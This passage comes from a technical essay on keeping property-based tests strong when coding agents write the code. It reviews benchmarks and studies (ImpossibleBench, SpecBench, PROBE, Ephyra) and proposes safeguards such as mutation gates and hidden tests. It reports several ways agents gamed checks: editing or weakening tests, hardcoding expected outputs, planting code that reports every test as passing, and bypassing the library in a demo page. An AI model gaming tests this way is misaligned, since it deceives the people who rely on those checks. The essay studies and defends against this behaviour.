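The agent's instructions may have encouraged the change. In its prompt, Maaz and colleagues call a test sound if it uses only inputs that the code expects, and complete if it uses all of them. When the two goals conflict, they tell the agent to prefer "sound but incomplete properties", which means missing valid inputs rather than drawing invalid ones. A generator that draws only distinct integers is sound but incomplete for `quicksort`.

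This preference suits a bug-hunting prompt, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's or maintainer's time, while a missed bug leaves the library no worse than before. In an acceptance test, a missed bug is worse than a false alarm, because it leads the team to accept faulty code rather than only delaying the decision. A team that reuses such a prompt for acceptance tests would therefore be asking for generators that are too narrow.

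The prompt's triage step also uses the code's callers to judge whether a failing input is realistic. For an established library, other people wrote many of those callers, so they are useful evidence. In a new program, the agent may have written the callers too, so the judgment would depend on the agent's own assumptions.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when they can't pass tests honestly. It takes short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and tasks that involve fixing real software projects from SWE-bench, then changes the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so `f(2) == 4` might become `f(2) == 5`. In the "conflicting" version, the tests include both assertions. Agents are told to follow the description and not to modify the tests,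 so any pass counts as cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* reports that GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. On those tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of test edits, special cases, recorded state and redefined comparisons.

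These models date from 2025. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on the LiveCodeBench tasks, always through special cases in the code. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, ran two models with downloadable weights on the same benchmark:

| Model | Runs that passed | Edited the tests | Fitted the code to the tests |
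|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18 of 197 (9%) | 13 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31 of 203 (15%) | 3 | 28 |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt, and it was lowest when the instructions were to stop and explain any flawed test. Because the rate depends on the setting as well as the model, the figures from the three papers are not directly comparable.

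The tests in *ImpossibleBench* are wrong by design, so the share of edited tests doesn't measure how often agents weaken them. If an agent changes `f(2) == 5` back to `f(2) == 4`, it disobeys its instructions but makes the test match the specification again, which is a repair by the documentation test. Deleting the whole test file would be a weakening, but the cheating rate counts both in the same way. Bobadilla and colleagues had a similar problem in four of their tasks, where the test file was too broken to run, and they note that changing it may have been a repair.

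The benchmark shows that many agents put passing the tests above the instructions, at least under some prompts, which makes deliberate weakening plausible. In the experiment by Bobadilla and colleagues, the agents had to give a reason for every command and file edit, and in 44 of the 49 cheating runs a stated reason disclosed what they were doing. One agent described "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". Lack of skill does not explain such a run well. In three of the other five runs, the agent edited a test and said only what was wrong with it, for example that an expected value was incorrect. Such a claim may be true in an impossible task.

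### Tampering in training and in merged code

*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's automated review of attempts at tasks that were not deliberately impossible. The review flagged overfitting to visible tests, which leaves the check unchanged, in 30% of runs. That is about eight times as often as it flagged tampering with the tests' oracle, the category closest to weakening a check. If this pattern holds elsewhere, agents fit code to the tests more often than they edit the tests.

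The paper also shows that when training rewards passing and there is no monitor, the model's pass rate can stay high while the share of tasks it solves legitimately falls sharply late in training. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the unmonitored model solved 40% of the tasks cleanly and passed another 29% in runs that used a suspicious shortcut. These shortcuts mostly involved looking up the original fix, not changing tests, so the result supports only the general point that training can teach a model to exploit gaps in a check.

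*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found a different pattern in ordinary software projects. It compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) from 391 Java repositories. Those with detectable agent involvement modified and deleted existing tests less often than those without, with odds ratios of 0.70–0.76 for modifying tests and 0.51–0.77 for deleting them. For example, if 20% of the pull requests without detectable agent involvement modified a test, about 15–16% of those with it would.

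This makes it unlikely that agents are deleting tests on a large scale in code that projects accept. But reviewers may have rejected the worst changes before they entered the sample, and developers worked alongside the agents. The comparison also counts how often tests changed, not whether they became weaker, so adding one `assume()` to a property and correcting a wrong expected value both count as modifying a test.

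### No direct measurement yet

No published study appears to have measured how often agents weaken properties or generators when they are under pressure to make them pass. The existing studies each cover part of the question:

| Evidence | Agents wrote or changed properties | Passing was the goal | The original check was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT-Bench's missed bugs | Yes | No | No original check |
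| The `ifftshift` case | Yes | No | Probably |
| *ImpossibleBench* | No, mostly fixed examples | Yes | No |
| *The Verification Horizon* | No, existing project tests | Yes | Usually |

In a related case, Keles reports that some agents working on Ephyra raised their measurements without finding more bugs, though they were trying to improve a test-quality score, not to get a program accepted.

PBT-Bench already has most of what a direct experiment would need. Its planted bugs come with patches that remove them and generators known to trigger them. Researchers could give an agent a library with a planted bug and a correct property that fails because of it, ask the agent to make the tests pass, and then run the edited test on the original faulty library. If the test no longer fails, even with many draws, the agent has weakened it, regardless of how it changed the library's code.

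The experiment should also include tests that fail only on inputs outside the documented domain. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never changing a test. Giving the same failing tests to agents asked to report bugs would provide a comparison. If agents excluded valid inputs in 10% of cases when reporting bugs and 30% when trying to make the tests pass, the 10% would be an estimate of the effect of lack of skill alone, and the extra 20 percentage points an estimate of the effect of pressure to pass.

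## How to keep the checks strong when an agent writes the code

Telling an agent not to weaken its tests helps only if the agent notices when it is doing so. Many agents in PBT-Bench filtered out inputs they needed, even though this lowered their scores. A team therefore needs safeguards that work whether or not the agent weakens the tests deliberately.

### Fixing the property before the code exists

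Suppose an agent misreads a request to sort a list and thinks the result should contain each value once. It writes the faulty quicksort and then this test:

```python
assert quicksort(xs) == sorted(set(xs))
```

When an agent writes both the code and its property, the same misreading of the requirement can end up in both. The test then passes for every input, so a better generator wouldn't help. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* calls this a "cycle of self-deception". To avoid it, someone other than the agent can write the property, the domain and the generator from the requirement before any code exists. The agent can then read these files and propose changes, but not make them.

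A simple model shows what this gains and costs. Suppose that a requirement has one plausible wrong reading and that any author adopts it 20% of the time. If one agent writes both the code and the property from the same reading, the program is wrong 20% of the time and always passes. With two independent authors, the outcomes are:

| Code | Property | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% | The code passes |
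| Wrong | Right | 16% | The test exposes the bug |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | False alarm |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | The bug gets through |

The share of undetected bugs falls from 20% to 4%, but 32% of the programs now fail. Half of those failures are false alarms, so someone has to determine which ones are real. Two copies of the same model would probably do worse, because they tend to misread the same sentences.

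Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect with example-based tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that language models had written for three sets of Python problems, excluding programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. Five models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in a new session from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written in the same session as the faulty code.

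Even without the shared session, showing a model the code along with the description lowered fault detection by 13 percentage points on average, and asking the model to reason step by step or review its own tests didn't help. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faults less frequently than tests written with the code, but they were more likely to expect the right answer when they did. This suggests that independence from the code matters more for the property than for the generator.

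The experiment used fairly small models, and tests that failed on the correct program didn't count, so the detection rates don't account for false alarms. Even the independent tests missed three quarters of these faults, so separate authorship removes one cause of weak tests but doesn't ensure that the second author writes good ones.

When a second author writes the tests, properties may work better than examples, because models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. In He and colleagues' experiment, this difference was largest on the hardest problems.

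### Where to keep the files

Storing tests where the agent can't write to them protects them better than a rule against editing them. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM in which people neither write nor review code. The team's early agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, and McCarthy notes that an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. The team now often stores its checks, called scenarios, outside the codebase. McCarthy gives no figures on how many bugs still get through.

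Making files read-only does not fully protect the checks if the agent's code runs in the same process as the test. A Python module could replace `is_sorted_copy` with a function that always returns `True`, without touching the file that defines it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found several weaknesses of this kind when they attacked early versions of the graders for their benchmark. A planted Java class reported every test as passing, and a C program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. Their graders now run the agent's code as a user without access to the expected outputs or the score. The test for `quicksort` can run the function in a separate process, send it each list, and accept only a plain list of numbers in return. This also stops the agent's code from passing by returning an object that redefines `==`, a trick described in *ImpossibleBench*.

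Setting this up takes some work, but reviewing the agent's proposals takes more. If most raw failures are false alarms, a busy team may start approving every proposed change, which would let the agent weaken the checks as easily as before.

### Checks that the agent cannot see

Separate authorship doesn't stop an agent from fitting its code to the tests. Hidden tests can reveal this. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has visible tests that exercise one feature at a time and hidden tests that combine the same features. For a program c, they define the gap as

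> Δ(c) = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. In one case, an agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It handled queries that joined tables and queries that grouped rows, but failed when a query did both.

The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's length. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Length explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

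In the most blatant case, the agent's C compiler was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure used only the visible score, so it selected the table.

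Zhao and colleagues' name for Δ, the "reward hacking gap", is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. An unfinished database with no exploits would also have a gap. A gap of zero doesn't prove the code correct, because the hidden tests are also finite.

Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones cut the gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points for the C compiler. A team can't assume that giving an agent more tests to pass will make it write a better program.

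Property-based tests have an advantage here because each run can draw new inputs. A team can show the agent a counterexample and still test the code on inputs the agent hasn't seen, which a hidden example can't do once it is revealed. This requires a new random seed for each run. Hypothesis uses a fixed seed by default on continuous integration servers, so a lookup table with answers to the same 100 lists would pass every time. The generator also has to combine features, because one that puts a single feature in each SQL query would miss the same bugs as SpecBench's visible tests.

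### When the agent can query the hidden tests

Hidden tests lose much of their value if the agent can run them as often as it likes. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another. In some runs, the agents could execute 222 hidden tests and see which passed, but could not see the tests' code. The tests needed a demo page that displayed the table.

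Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. Twelve runs had access, and in the eleven that used it, the programs passed 221 or 222 tests. In seven of those eleven, the demo page handled at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, without using the library. One agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file and wrote no library.

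The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they replaced one library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 fail.

The study covers only 18 runs of one task, but it suggests two precautions. A team can save some tests for a final run whose results the agent never sees, and it can test what it asked for rather than a demonstration of it. With the first precaution, though, an agent that learns only that it failed can't correct an honest mistake.

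Hidden tests can also be unfair. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that 61% of sampled tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench had tests that might reject valid solutions. They therefore derive each instruction and its hidden tests from the same document, such as a language standard, and give agents public checks for many steps so that the agents can confirm their reading of the instruction.

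### Three wrong sorting programs

Disabling code to see whether a test fails is a simple form of mutation testing. A team can apply the same idea to properties by accepting each one only if it fails on known wrong programs and passes on a correct one. Kiro's bug-fix workflow does this with a single wrong program, the version that contains the bug.

For quicksort, start with the correct version, which has `>=`, and make three mutants by changing one line in each:

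```python
# Drops repeats
larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]

# Sorts in descending order
return quicksort(larger) + [pivot] + quicksort(smaller)

# Overwrites larger elements with the pivot
larger = [pivot for x in rest if x >= pivot]
```

For [2, 1, 2, 3], they return [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 2, 1] and [1, 2, 2, 2]. The table shows which checks would catch them, given enough draws:

| Check | Drops repeats | Descending | Overwrites |
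|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | misses | catches | misses |
| Ordered, same length | catches | catches | misses |
| Ordered, same set of values | misses | catches | catches |
| Permutation | catches | misses | catches |
| Ordered, permutation, with `unique=True` | misses | catches | catches |
| Ordered, permutation | catches | catches | catches |

Only the full postcondition with an unrestricted generator passes the gate. If an agent later adds `unique=True`, deletes half of the property or catches the `AssertionError`, at least one mutant survives and the gate rejects the change, even if no reviewer notices the edit.

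The correct program is needed to expose checks that reject everything, since `assert False` would catch every mutant. Python's `sorted` can serve as the correct program here. If no correct program exists yet, a few correct answers worked out by hand can partly replace it, because a postcondition needs only an input and a result. For example, `is_sorted_copy([2, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2])` should return true, and the same call with `[1, 2]` as the result should return false.

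A single run isn't enough to test a generator. With lists of ten integers between 1 and 10,000, a run of 100 lists catches the first mutant 36% of the time. If the gate requires five runs in a row to catch the mutant, this generator passes 0.6% of the time. The same generator with integers between 1 and 1,000 passes about 95% of the time.

The gate adds computing time, since three mutants and five runs of 100 lists mean up to 1,500 extra calls. That is negligible for sorting but not for a compiler. The gate also covers only faults that someone thought of. For example, the check "ordered, same length and same set of values" catches all three mutants, even though it is weaker than the full postcondition. An agent that can see the mutants could also write a property that catches those three and little else, so the team should keep some of them hidden.

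### PROBE: searching for the wrong program that passes

A model can look for a new wrong program each time instead of relying on a fixed list. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system built around this idea. It has three agents: a Planner that proposes properties, a Generator that turns them into Hypothesis tests, and a Validator that attacks them.

The Planner must cite evidence for each property, such as a passage of documentation or a mathematical identity. It also looks for related functions, because an `encode` function with a matching `decode` suggests a round-trip property. Once a test passes on the real program, the Validator writes a plausible but wrong program and runs the test on it. If the wrong program passes, the Planner uses it to strengthen the property. For example, a sort that drops the last element passes a test that checks only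 that the list is in order. The process stops when the wrong program fails the test, when the Validator can't write one, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Li and colleagues measured the results with mutants from a separate tool, so the Validator had not written the faults that determined the score. With the model Qwen3-80B, PROBE caught 78% of 695 mutants, compared with 68% for the same model alone and 71% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. They also removed parts of the system and compared the mutation scores on functions for which every version produced a passing test:

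| Model | Full system | Without wrong programs | Without related functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-80B | 81.9% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 74.8% | 77.0% |

Removing the search for wrong programs cost 7.5 to 11.6 points, more than removing the related functions did for every model.

The researchers also ran PROBE on 21 Python libraries and standard modules. They checked its reports by hand and submitted 56. Developers confirmed 45 of these as previously unknown bugs and resolved 32, five of them by changing the documentation. One bug was a round-trip failure in the library Awkward Array, which saved the number −943305.0469559873 as JSON and read back a different one.

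Because of the extra rounds, the experiment cost $35 with PROBE, compared with $12 with Qwen3-80B alone. Stronger properties also risk being false. In a sample of 20 tests from each system, all of Claude Code's were valid and one of PROBE's was not. The invalid test was for a SymPy function that is documented to return "<" if a < b. The test asserted that x is smaller than x², but the function compares broad growth classes, and x and x² are in the same one.

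This mistake illustrates a limit of the method, which depends on the Validator correctly identifying wrong programs. If the Validator repeats the Planner's misreading, it will reject correct behaviour along with incorrect behaviour. PROBE also infers the valid inputs from error checks in the source code. That is reasonable for an established library, but in new code an agent could add a check that rejects lists with repeated elements, and PROBE might then stop testing those lists. Acceptance tests should take the valid inputs from the requirement instead.

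### Looking at what the generator drew

A surviving mutant shows that a check has a problem, but not necessarily the cause. Records of the generated inputs can show whether the generator is at fault. *Tyche* (Goldstein, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that displays these records as charts. One chart shows how many inputs were valid, invalid or duplicates, and others show features the programmer chooses, such as the size of a tree. In one example, the most common tree size was zero, which a passing test would not have revealed.

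Hypothesis can write the data for these charts to a file, with one line per input. Each line gives the input, whether it passed, failed or was discarded, and optionally the reason it was discarded. A programmer can add a feature to the data with a call such as `event("size", payload=len(xs))`.

To test whether the charts help, Goldstein and colleagues asked 40 people to rank three generators by their ability to find bugs, in each of four tasks. The researchers used planted bugs to determine the correct ranking. In three of the tasks, people made significantly fewer mistakes with Tyche than with Hypothesis's ordinary text output, and took about as long. The fourth task was too easy to show a difference. People's confidence had no clear relation to how well they did, which is a reason not to rely on a quick look at the examples. Most participants were students, and the researchers had chosen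 the features for them.

Tyche also revealed bugs in Hypothesis itself, including one that limited the size of inputs and another that badly skewed their distribution. A generator can therefore become too narrow without anyone editing it.

When an agent writes the tests, a person may never open the charts, but a program can check the same data. It can set a limit on discards, though this won't catch every filter that skews the inputs. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) points out that too many discards can make testing ineffective or skew the inputs, but a filter can exclude an important kind of input with few discards. For example, if a test generates lists of ten integers between 1 and 1,000, a filter that rejects lists with repeats discards only 4.4% of them, well under a 10% limit. If the generator excludes repeats with `unique=True` instead, there may be no discards to count.

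Requiring a minimum frequency, such as a repeat in at least 10% of the lists, makes the check fail after either edit. The count should include only lists that reached the end of the test. Otherwise, it would include inputs that were never checked because the test returned early. If the default generator produces too few repeats, Tjoa and colleagues' method can adjust its weights to meet a target. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean for proving facts about generators, including their distributions. In principle, a proof about the distribution could replace counting.

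It is safer to keep past counterexamples in a separate test without filters, because a call to `assume()` inside a test can discard them even if they are given with `@example`. Changes to the generator don't remove them. Hypothesis runs an `@example` input even if the generator could never draw it, so [0, 0] still runs under `unique=True`. The list of counterexamples will grow, and if a false one is on it, correct programs would fail until someone removes it.

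Finally, the team can record every kind of input that the checks exclude, along with the passage of the requirement that justifies the exclusion. This stops exclusions from accumulating unnoticed, but only if someone reads the passages.

### Ephyra's checks and how agents got around the metrics

In Ephyra, Keles builds several of these ideas into a testing library for Rust. The programmer writes a function that decides whether an input is valid, and an agent writes the generator. The library then draws 10,000 inputs by default and checks for each one that:

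- the input is valid;
- up to 64 simpler versions proposed by the shrinker are valid and differ from the original;
- repeated shrinking stays valid, never returns to an earlier value and ends within 1,000 steps;
- four random variations of the input are valid;
- every metric, such as the length of a web address, is a finite number.

These checks prevent false alarms from invalid inputs, but they don't prevent a generator from being too narrow. A generator that always returned [0] could pass all of them. The metrics and code coverage are supposed to encourage more varied inputs.

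People using this approach interactively with agents found 167 bugs in six systems, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. In a more automated campaign, agents tested five other systems for about eight hours each and found 80 bugs for $330, or about $4 per bug. Later runs brought the total to 349. Keles doesn't attribute these results to Ephyra's design alone, and expects other libraries to give similar results with a similar loop.

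The required frequency of repeats has the same weakness as the metrics that Keles's agents could raise without making the tests better at finding bugs. A generator could return [0, 0] in a fifth of its draws and lists of distinct numbers otherwise. It would meet the requirement and catch the faulty quicksort, but a program that keeps at most two copies of each value would always pass the tests. The team could add that program to its mutants, but an agent could then find another gap. Measuring success by hidden mutants makes such gaps harder to exploit, because the agent can't see which faulty programs its tests must catch.

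### An acceptance specification for `sort_integers`

A team can combine these safeguards for a single function. The person who owns the requirement writes it down before the agent starts:

> Given any finite list of integers, return a list of the same integers in ascending order, with each value as often as before.

The owner also approves this file, which the agent can read but not change. The imports and `is_sorted_copy` are omitted:

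```python
@icontract.require(lambda xs: all(isinstance(x, int) for x in xs))
@icontract.snapshot(lambda xs: xs[:])
@icontract.ensure(lambda OLD, result: is_sorted_copy(OLD.xs, result))
def sort_integers(xs):
    return quicksort(xs)          # the agent's function

checked = []

@settings(max_examples=2000, derandomize=False)
@given(st.lists(st.integers(-5, 5)) | st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_random_lists(xs):
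    sort_integers(xs)
    checked.append(xs)

def test_fixed_lists():
    for xs in [[], [0, 0], [2, 1, 2], list(range(2000)), [0] * 2000]:
        sort_integers(xs)

def test_generator():
    n = len(checked)
    repeats = sum(len(set(xs)) < len(xs) for xs in checked)
    long = sum(len(xs) >= 10 for xs in checked)
    assert n >= 1000
    assert repeats >= 0.10 * n
    assert long >= 0.05 * n
```

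The contract is in the owner's file and wraps the agent's function, so the agent can't remove it. The tests use it as their property, and it also checks real calls in production. The generator mixes Hypothesis's full range of integers with a narrow range in which repeats are common. Five integers drawn uniformly from −5 to 5 contain a repeat about 66% of the time. The setting `derandomize=False` gives each run new inputs. The last test must run after the random one, and its thresholds are a matter of judgment.

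The gate runs only `test_random_lists`, five times on each of the three mutants and once on `sorted`. It leaves out the fixed lists because each mutant would crash on at least one of the long ones, and the crash would hide a weak property. The gate also detects a disabled contract, for example one turned off by Python's `-O` option, because all three mutants then pass.

The corrected quicksort doesn't meet this specification yet, because sorting `list(range(2000))` exceeds Python's recursion limit. Choosing the pivot at random would almost certainly fix this, but a list of 2,000 zeros would still fail because every element equal to the pivot goes into the same group. The agent also has to put elements equal to the pivot into a third group that needs no further sorting.

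An agent might instead argue that nobody sorts such lists. The specification therefore needs a rule for disputed counterexamples, and *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model. The researchers looked for mistakes in 4,487 agent submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. A new test counted against a submission only if it checked something the task required, passed on the reference solution and failed on the submission. A second agent judged what the task required without consulting the reference solution, because that solution may include choices the task left open. By this standard, 34.4% of the submissions were wrong. If the task was ambiguous, the researchers could report a defect in the task instead.

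For `sort_integers`, the rule could be:

1. A failure blocks acceptance until someone resolves it.
2. To dispute a failure, the agent submits the input, the relevant words of the requirement and the smallest change that would exclude the input.
3. A reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's code decides from the requirement alone.
4. If the requirement doesn't settle the question, the owner decides and rewrites it.
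5. After any change to the checks, the gate and all past counterexamples run again, and the team records what the change excluded and why.

Here is how the rule would apply to four failures:

| Failure | Agent's proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] gives [0] | Exclude lists with repeats | Reject: each value must occur as often as before |
| `list(range(2000))` causes a crash | Allow at most 900 elements | Reject: the requirement covers any finite list |
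| A live call with `["b", "a"]` violates the precondition | Leave the function alone and fix the caller | Accept: these are not integers |
| A live call with `[True, 0]` causes an error in the agent's code | Exclude `True` and `False` | Ask the owner |

The last case is ambiguous. Python treats `True` as an integer equal to 1, so the call satisfies the precondition, but the owner may never have thought about it. If the owner decides to exclude such values, the requirement and the precondition both change. Otherwise the agent has to correct its code, and `[True, 0]` is added to the fixed lists.
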